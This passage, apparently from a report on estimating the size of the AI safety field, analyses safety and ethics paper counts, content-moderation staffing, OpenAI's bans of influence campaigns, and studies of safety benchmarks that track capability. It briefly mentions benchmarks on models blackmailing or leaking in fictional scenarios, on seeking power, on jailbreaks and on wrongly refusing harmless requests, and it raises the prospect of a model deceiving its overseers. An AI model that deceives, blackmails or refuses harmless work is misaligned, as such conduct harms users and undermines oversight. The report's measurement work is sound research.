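However, Roytburg and Miller classified 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) as mixed because these authors' papers matched both safety and ethics keywords. The 83.1% calculation seems to have either left them out or assigned each of them to one side, and either way it makes the division look sharper than it is.

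With two groups of similar size, about half of all links would stay within a group by chance. Roytburg and Miller used two tests to check whether chance could explain the 83.1% homophily they found, repeating each 1,000 times. In one, they kept the network unchanged and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of collaborators but changed who worked with whom. Homophily that high almost never occurred in either test.

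Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the labeling method may explain part of it. Authors get their labels from their papers, so two students who wrote both of their papers together always get the same label. Shuffling the labels breaks this link, which makes the real network look more divided by comparison.

Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety author and an ethics author. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from a few people having many collaborators, whatever their subject.

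By another of their measures, chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics author pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random, but only 15.0% of pairs within ethics. An ethics author is slightly more likely to be that close to a safety author than to another ethics author, which suggests that ethics research is itself rather scattered.

The mixed authors create a risk of double counting. In the full data, 9,634 authors worked purely on safety, 7,264 purely on ethics, and 3,792 on both. Someone who counted everyone with any safety work, then everyone with any ethics work, and added the two would get

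(9,634 + 3,792) + (7,264 + 3,792) = 24,482

There are only 20,690 authors, so this total is 18% too high.

### Whose harms the papers mention

Silva and Oduro recorded whether each paper's abstract mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups, counting even a single sentence. Only 246 of the 2,182 safety abstracts (11.3%) did, compared with 3,286 of the 4,226 ethics abstracts (77.8%).

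Some of this gap comes from the coding rules. Silva and Oduro define AI ethics as research on harms to people and groups, which almost guarantees a high figure for ethics. They also did not count a mention of catastrophic risk or "harmful content" alone, so a paper on stopping a model from helping to build a weapon could count as mentioning no harm to people. Within safety, the figure ranges from 2% for papers on interpretability to 46% for those on auditing and third-party evaluation.

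In a count of abstracts, 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race, 6 of them only as an attribute in a dataset. None of the 2,182 names Black or African-diaspora communities, whereas 77 ethics papers do. The count misses papers that discuss race only in the main text.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that it is "partly true by construction" that race research counts as ethics. They classify research on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. They therefore rely on three other measures: how often safety papers discuss race, which words abstracts use for racial harm, and where the papers appear.

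The first of these still depends on the rules, which have already moved most bias research out of the safety class. The other two are more convincing. Of the 254 papers that focus on race across both classes, only 3 describe racial harm in safety terms, and 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that publish only 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

Some of these papers are about safety measures. Several found that filters for toxic language or hate speech harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem. An estimator who included only papers that use safety vocabulary would miss them.

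Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm counts as catastrophe or bias depends on who suffers it, not on how severe it is. Their data show fairly clearly how researchers divide the subject, but are much weaker evidence of why they divide it that way.

### The case for a combined total

Discriminatory systems can seriously harm people, as misaligned ones can, so the broad definition favored by Harding and Kirk-Giannini covers both. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, add three practical objections to treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk. This framing may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt predictions of catastrophe against safety measures in general.

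They support their case with a review of 383 papers. They selected these from 2,783 papers, which they found by searching two databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align" and by following citations. The largest group was about noisy data and outliers. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, reports that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce risks.

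The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research has long covered much more than extinction. But a search for "robust" is bound to find papers on noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also didn't search for "fairness", "bias" or "accountability", so their results support counting reliability research more directly than counting ethics. They ended the search in November 2023, before most of the recent growth in safety papers, and left out online forums where people discuss existential risk.

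Overlapping methods are another reason to count AI safety and AI ethics together. Roytburg and Miller suggest that auditors could use interpretability tools from safety, and that safety researchers could use participatory methods from ethics to decide which human values a model should follow.

Governments have sometimes used the word "safety" this broadly too. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, in which safety seemed to include issues as varied as civil rights, job disruption and biosecurity.

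Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that fixes for today's systems won't work on a superintelligent one by arguing that safety engineering has always been incremental. Early aircraft inspections, for example, developed into today's strict rules as people learned from failures. This analogy is least helpful for the harms the narrow definition covers, because nobody could learn from an extinction.

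### The case for separate totals

Combining safety and ethics papers into one total can obscure changes that matter to both communities. In Silva and Oduro's data, safety papers rose 38-fold, from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while ethics papers rose less than fourfold, from 318 to 1,213. The combined total rose about sevenfold, from 352 to 2,495. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the same period. Anyone who suspects that safety is drawing people away from ethics needs separate counts, as does a funder who supports only one of the two.

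Some ethics researchers also reject the safety label. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that some researchers question whether the AI safety community contributes anything distinctive. Silva and Oduro cite a paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that traces much of the AI safety movement's thinking to eugenics. Silva and Oduro warn against using their findings as a reason to absorb research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms".

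An estimator can still include these people under the broad definition, whatever they call their work. But labeling the published total "AI safety researchers" would suggest that everyone counted sees themselves as part of one field. "AI safety and ethics researchers" would be more accurate.

### Papers, staff and budgets in responsible AI

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), defines responsible AI very broadly, as practices and governance mechanisms designed to make AI systems safe, fair and beneficial, and to ensure that they perform as intended. By this definition, AI safety is one part of responsible AI.

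A keyword search of six conferences found 1,521 responsible-AI papers in 2025, up 19% from 2024. Of these, 641 were about security and safety, 462 about fairness and bias, 405 about transparency and explainability, and 248 about privacy and data governance. The groups add up to more than 1,521 because a paper can belong to several. An estimator who already has a safety total should add at most the 880 papers outside the security and safety group, to avoid counting many papers twice.

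Stanford HAI also surveyed companies with the consulting firm McKinsey. Here, investment in responsible AI includes hiring specialists, building or buying technical systems, and paying for legal services. Among companies with at least $30 billion in revenue, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more, including 22% that budgeted at least $50 million. For every 100 such companies, that implies at least

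(22 × $50 million) + (19 × $25 million) = $1.575 billion

These are survey answers about planned spending, not audited accounts, and the survey left out China. But they show that if AI safety is defined broadly enough, a budget total could be mostly compliance spending by big companies that only use AI.

Survey percentages are also easy to mistake for staff numbers. The report's detailed results show that the share of companies giving AI-specific governance roles the main responsibility for AI governance rose from 14% to 17%, but one of its highlights is that such roles "grew 17%" in 2025. The number of people in these roles could have grown by much more or much less than 17%.

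The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the software company Credo AI published the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories answered the report's survey in spring 2024, and 77% said their organization was currently working on AI governance. Among organizations not yet using AI, the figure was 30%. The question set no minimum amount of work, so a company with a written policy and no dedicated staff could answer yes.

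Much of this work is part-time. In the same survey, 59% of privacy departments were gaining extra responsibility for AI governance. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024) found that over 80% of privacy professionals had taken on duties beyond their privacy jobs. The professional association ISACA found that the median privacy team has five people, down from eight a year earlier. If all five spend a tenth of their time on AI governance, the team adds only half an FTE.

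Public research money is easier to find when a government announces it as a safety program. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson mention the £100 million that Britain invested in a taskforce on large AI models in 2023. Other public money is spread across ordinary research grants. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, for example, had support from Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council and a publicly funded training center for language technology. A search limited to programs with "AI safety" in their names would miss both of these funders.

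### How much ethics adds to a paper count

The table shows what happens when an estimator adds ethics papers to safety papers in the two conference datasets that classify both.

| | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 2,182 | 2,874 |
| Mixed papers | No such class | 609 |
| Ethics papers | 4,226 | 2,959 |
| Combined total | 6,408 | 6,442 |
| Combined total ÷ safety papers | 2.9 | 2.2 |

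The combined totals differ by only 34 papers, but this is mostly a coincidence. Silva and Oduro's first screening put only about 61% of the papers they could match from the other dataset into either safety or ethics.

A combined total avoids disputes over the line between safety and ethics. A paper on how a hate-speech filter treats speakers of African American English counts once toward the 6,408 whether it is classed as safety or ethics. The line between safety and reliability still matters as much as before, because Silva and Oduro's combined total excludes reliability research.

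## Content moderation and trust-and-safety staff

Trust-and-safety teams protect the users of online services from abusive content and conduct. They include far more people than any other group in the dispute over what counts as AI safety work. Meta reports having about 40,000 people working on "safety and security", roughly 36 times the 2025 estimate of 1,100 FTEs for the whole AI safety field. But much of the harm they deal with comes from people rather than AI systems, so even the broad definition may exclude most of these staff.

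### What the teams do

Social media platforms act against illegal posts and posts that break their own rules, such as limits on nudity. They can remove a post, show it to fewer people, stop its author from earning money on it or suspend the author's account. According to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, human moderators judge the cases that software can't settle.

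Automated systems and people share the work of content moderation. Meta (2025) reports 23.8 million removals of posts and similar content from Facebook in the European Union in the first half of 2025, almost half of them for spam. Automated systems made more than 99% of the spam removals, but only 15% of those for bullying and harassment and 11% of those for violence and incitement. A threat and a joke between friends can use the same words, so people still have to judge many of these posts.

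At AI companies, the equivalent teams write the rules on how people may use a model, and look for and ban accounts that break them. They also try to stop people from using models to sexually exploit children. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include romance scams, attempts to target individuals and covert political influence. A platform's moderators mostly judge posts that other people can see, while investigators at an AI company look at users' requests to a model, which may never become public.

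### How many people moderate platforms

The best public figures come from reports required by the European Union's Digital Services Act. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report on their moderation every six months, including their moderators' qualifications and languages. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms first used a standard template for these reports in February 2026.

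| Company | People | Period | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 40,000 | First half of 2025 | Everyone working on "safety and security" |
| Meta | 7,932 | First half of 2025 | Reviewers for official EU languages, Facebook and Instagram combined |
| Meta | About 4,600 | First half of 2025 | Reviewers worldwide of content that needs no particular language |
| Meta | About 5,900 | First half of 2026 | EU moderators |
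| TikTok | 3,738 | First half of 2026 | EU moderators |
| YouTube | 6,024 | Second half of 2025 | Moderators not assigned to a language |

The 40,000 figure is the easiest of these to misuse, because Meta doesn't say how many of those people are moderators, engineers, security staff or contractors. The two groups of reviewers in the same report add up to about 12,500, less than a third of the total. The rest must include reviewers for other languages, since the team covers more than 80 languages, and presumably many people who don't review content.

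Meta says it uses outside companies to help with content review, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of them. A count of Meta's employees would therefore miss many of its reviewers.

The newest figures are lower. Social Media Today reports that Meta's count of EU moderators fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its latest report. It also reports that TikTok has 3,738, which is 64 more than six months earlier. That is still 41% below the 6,354 that *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reports for the first half of 2024.

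The term "EU moderator" can also be misleading. Two thirds of Meta's 7,932 reviewers worked in Spanish or Portuguese, although Spain and Portugal have only about 13% of Facebook's EU users. Meta's teams for those languages also cover countries outside the EU, so many of these reviewers probably spend much of their time on posts from Latin America.

Adding up moderators by language can also produce a false total. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, audited the first standardized transparency reports, which cover the second half of 2025. Platforms could count a moderator once for each language. Meta listed all of its moderators as proficient in English, but only 4% worked exclusively in it, so adding up the languages would count nearly everyone at least twice. X reported more English-speaking moderators than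 moderators in total, and YouTube didn't explain what its 6,024 people do.

None of these figures can safely be treated as FTEs. The Danish study found that few platforms say whether their moderators work full-time or only a few hours a month. The counts can also change after publication. For example, Meta first reported 6 Danish-speaking moderators for the second half of 2023, then raised the figure to 25.

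Spending is harder to estimate because Meta's staffing figures come without a budget. According to a news headline listed in the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), replacing most human reviewers could save the company billions. If so, moderation must cost Meta billions, but the headline gives no time period and can't replace financial accounts.

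AI companies' trust-and-safety teams are even harder to count. The Commission's list of services that file these reports doesn't include ChatGPT or Claude, so there is no comparable official figure for OpenAI or Anthropic. Olson's figure of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI may include some trust-and-safety staff.

### Four kinds of work

"Content moderation" can refer to at least four kinds of work, and the definitions treat them differently. A headcount can't include software, so for the second kind the table shows whether to count the people who build and maintain the system.

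| Work | Narrow definition | Broad definition | Unintended behavior only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People moderate human posts | No | Only where AI contributes to the harm | No |
| AI systems moderate human posts | No | Staff who reduce the system's own errors | Staff who reduce the system's own errors |
| People screen what AI models produce | Only for catastrophic risks | Yes | Disputed if a user intends the harm |
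| Workers label harmful text to train models | Only for catastrophic risks | Yes, if the labels make a model safer | Yes, if the labels prevent unwanted output |

A moderator who removes a fake nude picture that one teenager made of another with an image generator prevents harm from an AI system. Removing a cruel comment that the teenager wrote also prevents harm, but not harm from AI. The share of a moderator's time that counts under the broad definition should therefore depend on how much of the material is AI-generated.

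The official data are almost useless for estimating that share. Platforms submit their moderation decisions to an EU database, which has a category for synthetic media. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok never used this category in the second half of 2025, while X applied it to almost all of its roughly 218,000 decisions. An estimate based on these labels would count none of TikTok's moderators and nearly all of X's.

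The earlier table counted the hypothetical AI company's 12 content moderators in full under the broad definition. That is right if they screen what the company's model produces. If the company also runs a social network and they review its users' posts, the count should exclude most of their time.

Engineers who build AI systems to moderate human posts are mostly using AI to address a problem that exists without it, and ETO excludes such work from AI safety research. But a moderation system can also do harm by removing legitimate posts. Facebook later reversed 24.7% of the automated decisions it made on Maltese content in the first half of 2025, and 5.9% of those on Slovenian content. Someone who works to lower the Maltese figure is making an AI system safer in the broad sense, even if a teammate who trains it to recognize more kinds of spam is not.

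Automation also makes a count of moderators unstable. According to RTÉ, Meta said in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside vendors as it deployed more advanced AI, though people would still review some content. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of human review requests. This may explain part of the fall from 7,700 to 5,900 moderators. That drop of 1,800 exceeds the 2025 estimate for the whole AI safety field, so a total that included these moderators could shrink even if every AI safety organization were hiring.

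People who screen a model's output or users' requests to it fit the broad definition best, because the harm they prevent directly involves an AI system. The narrow definition includes the time an investigator spends on, for example, users seeking help with biological weapons, but not time spent on romance scams.

Workers who label harmful text are easy to overlook because their labels become part of a training dataset. Their work can help a model recognize abuse or avoid producing it. ETO usually excludes research on producing labeled data, but includes it when the data directly affect a system's side effects in use. A rule based on intent might exclude many of these workers because they may not know what their labels are for.

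The same person can also be both a moderator and a data labeler. When Meta's reviewers act on a post, they mark which policy it breaks, and Meta uses those labels to train its moderation systems. Anyone counting moderators and data labelers separately would have to avoid counting these reviewers twice.

### OpenAI's bans of October 2026

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two influence campaigns, one run from Russia and one from Iran. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how both groups hid behind apparently independent sources.

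The Russian operators ran a supposed research organization in Latin America, the Social Research Center. Its local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and much of what it published seems to have been their own research. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

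However, they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material with its models.

The Iranian operators pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven fake journalists. OpenAI found that about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, had published or republished nearly 100 such articles. The operators used ChatGPT to improve articles and prepare pitches to editors. They also generated social media comments, which attracted little attention.

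The broad definition includes the investigators who found these accounts, because they stopped people from using an AI system to deceive the public. The narrow one probably doesn't, since neither campaign came close to a catastrophe. Under a definition limited to unintended behavior, their status is disputed, as it is for other people who work against misuse.

OpenAI's labels are inconsistent here too. It filed *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* under "Safety", but filed *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published six weeks earlier, under "Global Affairs". Both posts are about bans on accounts that promoted a supposedly independent organization.

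### Whether these teams belong in the count

The main argument for counting these teams is that misuse is one of the harms of AI, and they stop it every day. It would be odd to count a researcher who writes about AI-assisted propaganda but not an investigator who finds the propagandists and closes their accounts.

A broader version of the argument would also include many ordinary moderators. The OECD's definition of an AI system, which ETO uses, covers systems that produce recommendations, so it can include the software that selects which posts a user sees. If that software keeps showing videos about self-harm to a depressed teenager, the harm comes partly from an AI system. The Danish study found that more than half of TikTok's moderation decisions restricted who could see content, which can mean changing what its software recommends. But a moderator who deletes a video doesn't change the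 recommendation system, which can still recommend similar videos. The argument works better for staff who change how the system selects videos.

The case against counting these staff is that most trust-and-safety work predates today's AI models and would continue without them. Facebook would still have spam, bullying and counterfeit goods. OpenAI's investigators also inherited much of their work from social media platforms. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, OpenAI credited years of detailed threat reporting by platforms and independent researchers with making its investigations possible. In October 2026 it wrote that two new campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

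Bans may also achieve less than they seem to. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes the operations as shut down, but a ban only removes access to OpenAI's models, and people can open new accounts or switch to another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation exposed by Anthropic that was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. This is a reason to doubt how much harm bans prevent, but content moderators face the same problem when banned users return, and alignment research can fail too.

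The objection that the work predates AI is a strong reason not to count Meta's 5,900 EU moderators, but a much weaker reason not to count OpenAI's investigators. Russian propagandists would exist without ChatGPT, but the job of finding and banning their ChatGPT accounts exists only because of it. A reasonable broad count would therefore include investigators at AI companies in full, and platform moderators only for the time they spend on harm from AI systems. The platforms don't publish that share, so any figure for it would be a guess. Meta and TikTok have about 9,600 EU moderators between them, so each percentage point would add at most about 96 FTEs.

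## Safety benchmarks that track general capability

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers often present a method as safety work because it raises a model's score on a safety benchmark. If that benchmark mostly measures how capable a model is, anyone estimating the size of the field will count ordinary progress in AI as safety work. For example, a team might make a model larger without changing anything else, find that it repeats fewer falsehoods on a truthfulness test, and accurately report this in an abstract. Software that sorts abstracts would probably label the paper as safety.

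The NeurIPS paper *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how many safety benchmarks have this problem. A longer version, posted separately, has somewhat different models and results.

### How the method works

The researchers started with a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark, such as tests of math, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so they could compare hard and easy tests.

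They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that best separates the models. This sum is called the first principal component, and it gives each model a capability score:

capability score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ × zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight. Benchmarks that agree closely with the others get more weight.

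Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark. This correlation measures how similarly two lists rank the same models, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

The table shows the method with five invented models, two capability benchmarks (math and knowledge) and two safety benchmarks (truthfulness and jailbreak resistance).

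| Model | Math | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.89 | 30 | 55 |
| B | 30 | 55 | −0.72 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 50 | −0.45 | 40 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 0.95 | 60 | 75 |
| E | 60 | 85 | 2.12 | 70 | 50 |

With only two capability benchmarks that rise together, both get a weight of about 0.71. Model D is 0.71 standard deviations above average in math and 0.63 above average in knowledge, so its capability score is

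(0.71 × 0.71) + (0.71 × 0.63) ≈ 0.95

The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The truthfulness ranking differs from the capability ranking only in the order of B and C, so Σd² is 2. For jailbreak resistance, Σd² is 26.

Truthfulness: 1 − (6 × 2) / 120 = 0.90

Jailbreak resistance: 1 − (6 × 26) / 120 = −0.30

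A sixth model that beat E in math and knowledge would probably beat it in truthfulness too, even if its developers had done no safety work. But being better at math and knowledge would not be a reason to expect it to resist jailbreaks better.

### Which benchmarks tracked capability

The conference version covered 22 chat models, 24 base models and 14 capability benchmarks. The longer version covered 26 chat models, 27 base models and 12 capability benchmarks. A base model is trained only to continue text, while a chat model is trained further to follow instructions. In both versions, the first principal component explained about 71% of the variance in the chat models' capability results, so one number captured most of the differences between the models' results.

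The correlations below are for chat models and come from Ren and colleagues' longer version, converted from percentages.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Drawing correct inferences from text chosen to fool older models | 0.82 |
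| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers in conversation that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

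For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of about 0.82. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 0.40 low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested were closely tied to capability.

WMDP scores correlate with capability almost as strongly as QuALITY scores do, but negatively. A developer can't improve its WMDP score just by training a bigger model, so the benchmark doesn't inflate a count of safety work in this way. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that GPT-5 may be judged worse than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't.

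Whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the questions. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that always reports 60% confidence on yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that reports 90% and is right 90% of the time. But the second model has a better Brier score (0.09 versus 0.24, where lower is better), because this common measure also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, rankings by Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

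The two versions of the paper differ in places. MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that tests whether a model seeks power or behaves unethically, has correlations with general capability of 0.46 to 0.55 in the conference version and −0.46 to −0.53 in the longer one. The sizes are so similar that the scale is probably reversed in one version. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is classified as a capability benchmark in the conference version. The longer version classifies it as a safety benchmark because some researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do.

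### The rule and what it would remove

Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety, within machine-learning research, as a set of goals that researchers can separate empirically from general gains in capability. Under this definition, a count of the field would include work on problems that scale alone doesn't solve. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who also worked on this study, had earlier asked researchers to judge whether their own work improved the balance between safety and capabilities, whereas the new definition uses a measurement instead.

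Excluding work measured by benchmarks that track general capability would remove much of the research evaluated with tests of human preference, truthfulness or question answering, and some older robustness research. It would keep work on jailbreaks, sycophancy, hazardous knowledge and many kinds of bias. The rule therefore matches neither the narrow nor the broad definition, since it can exclude alignment research aimed at preventing a catastrophe and include work to reduce stereotypes.

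Excluding papers that rely on these benchmarks could lower a paper count substantially. Alignment training and scalable oversight (research on supervising models that people can't easily check) make up 27% of the conference tracker's 2,328 safety papers, or about 630. Many of those papers probably use other kinds of evidence, so the number excluded from these categories would be lower.

"Around half" is a share of benchmarks, not of papers or people, so halving a total because of it would be a mistake. The study left out transparency research and other areas without well-established benchmarks, so it can't be used to decide whether to count the 761 interpretability papers in Silva and Oduro's data. It is also irrelevant to counting policy staff.

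### Objections and replies

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarized the study for an online forum, where readers raised several objections. One argued that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, so a correlation may reflect what developers have done in the past and not what a benchmark measures. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their newest models, WMDP scores could start rising with capability although the questions hadn't changed. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by deliberately choosing models with a lot of safety training.

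adamk agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't show an intrinsic connection. He saw them as a starting point for finding out which problems will persist, and thought the method made most sense for models with similar training.

Base models provide a partial check because they haven't had a chat model's additional training. Their scores still correlated with general capability at 0.91 for QuALITY and 0.70 for multiple-choice TruthfulQA, so safety training is unlikely to be the main explanation for those results. The objection is stronger for human-written jailbreaks, where the correlation was −0.79 in base models but only −0.31 in chat models, which suggests that training changed the relationship a lot.

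A benchmark can also track capability and still respond to targeted work. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the scores, so if five models score 50.1, 50.2, 50.3, 50.4 and 50.5 in order of capability, the correlation between capability and score is 1. If a new training method raises one of them to 60, scale is a poor explanation for the gain. Another reader made a related point about the slope of the relationship, and adamk agreed that targeted improvements should usually stand out when models' scores are close together.

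Researchers can separate a safety method's effect from that of general capability by testing the same model with and without the method. Ren and colleagues think a norm of making such comparisons would be too weak, since researchers have dropped similar controls before. But someone estimating the field's size can check whether each paper that uses TruthfulQA reports this comparison, which seems fairer than excluding them all.

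Some readers may also object that a problem that scale solves is still a safety problem. If a more capable model stops giving dangerous medical advice, patients are safer whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that measuring such properties is useful, that a high correlation on a meaningful safety benchmark is good news, and that scale may improve a property without completely fixing it. They argue that researchers should spend their limited time on problems that more capable models won't solve by default.

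Excluding work on safety benchmarks that track general capability has the same drawback as excluding work that companies would have done anyway. Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to find training methods that make safety improve with capability, but under this rule each success would exclude later work on that problem from the count.

A high correlation may also mean that the benchmark is a poor measure of the problem. MT-Bench mostly rewards helpful, competent answers, so its correlation of 0.79 with general capability is little evidence about whether making a model larger will stop it from deceiving its overseers. The study is better evidence against using MT-Bench to show progress on alignment than against counting alignment research as safety work.

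### Tests on newer models

All of these correlations come from models released in 2024 or earlier, which are far weaker than today's. adamk and colleagues expected some of the results to change. TruthfulQA, for instance, had seemed less closely tied to scale in weaker models.

The broadest later test mostly supports the original concern. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, and dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable or nearly uniform results. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others on the same safety topic, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

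One example is BBQ, a bias benchmark. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and it is often the only bias result companies report for a new model.

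Desai and colleagues also found clear exceptions. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests ranked models in nearly the opposite order from tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, so neither set measures only general ability. Safety benchmarks on the same topic often correlated weakly with each other, which can make their correlations with capability look strong by comparison.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) also reports that safety benchmarks do not measure a single trait. Across eight benchmarks and 134 models, one factor explained only 47% of the variance, and it took three to fit the results well. This is a reason to apply the rule to each benchmark separately rather than to "safety" as a whole.

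Studies of AI agents give more mixed results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. One of these, R-Judge, has a model read records of agents' actions and decide whether they were unsafe. Models' usual R-Judge scores correlated at 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognized correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. R-Judge could therefore pass or fail the rule depending on how researchers score it.

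That correlation of 0.16 was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models, which is a good reason to distrust correlations from small samples. They also compared capability with how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and found a correlation of −0.44 for 21 models and −0.16 for 40. These samples were too small to show that the relationship had changed. Models from different developers differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar, which suggests that developers' choices matter.

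Other benchmarks point in different directions:

- **Little connection:** *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and a model's tendency to behave safely.
- **A positive connection:** in *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, more capable models were generally safer. The comparison left out runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task.
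- **A connection that disappeared:** *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 models in 10 languages. Higher scores on a general test went with fewer successful attacks, with a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages, it was −0.03.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights, provides some of the newest evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score of all 15 models but was only slightly better at avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability. Under Ren and colleagues' rule, there would be a good case for counting work that improved harm-avoidance scores on this benchmark as safety research.

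## Relabeling and safety-washing

A total can also change because people rename work. Relabeling means starting or ceasing to call work "safety" without changing the work itself. Safety-washing means presenting work or an organization as safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is. Relabeling can be honest, as when a new manager gives a team a clearer name. Safety-washing doesn't require a new name, since a company can publicize a real safety team while ignoring its advice.

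### Four mechanisms

A count of safety work can go wrong when a company renames an existing team, researchers describe a paper or grant proposal in safety terms to win funding, someone counts all of a mixed budget as safety, or a company breaks a promise. The table gives an invented example of each, using a narrow definition of safety work.

| What happens | What a careless estimator adds | Actual safety work added |
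|---|---|---|
| A company renames its 8 robustness engineers the "AI safety team" | 8 FTEs | 0 |
| A laboratory adds a paragraph on AI risk to a $1 million project it had already planned | $1 million | $0 |
| A company spends 8% of its $50 million budget on safety, and the estimator counts it all | $50 million | $4 million |
| A company promises to hire 20 safety researchers and hires 5 | 20 FTEs | 5 FTEs |

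If safety work is defined broadly enough to include robustness research, the engineers' new name would be accurate, and an estimator who had previously left them out would correct a mistake by counting them.

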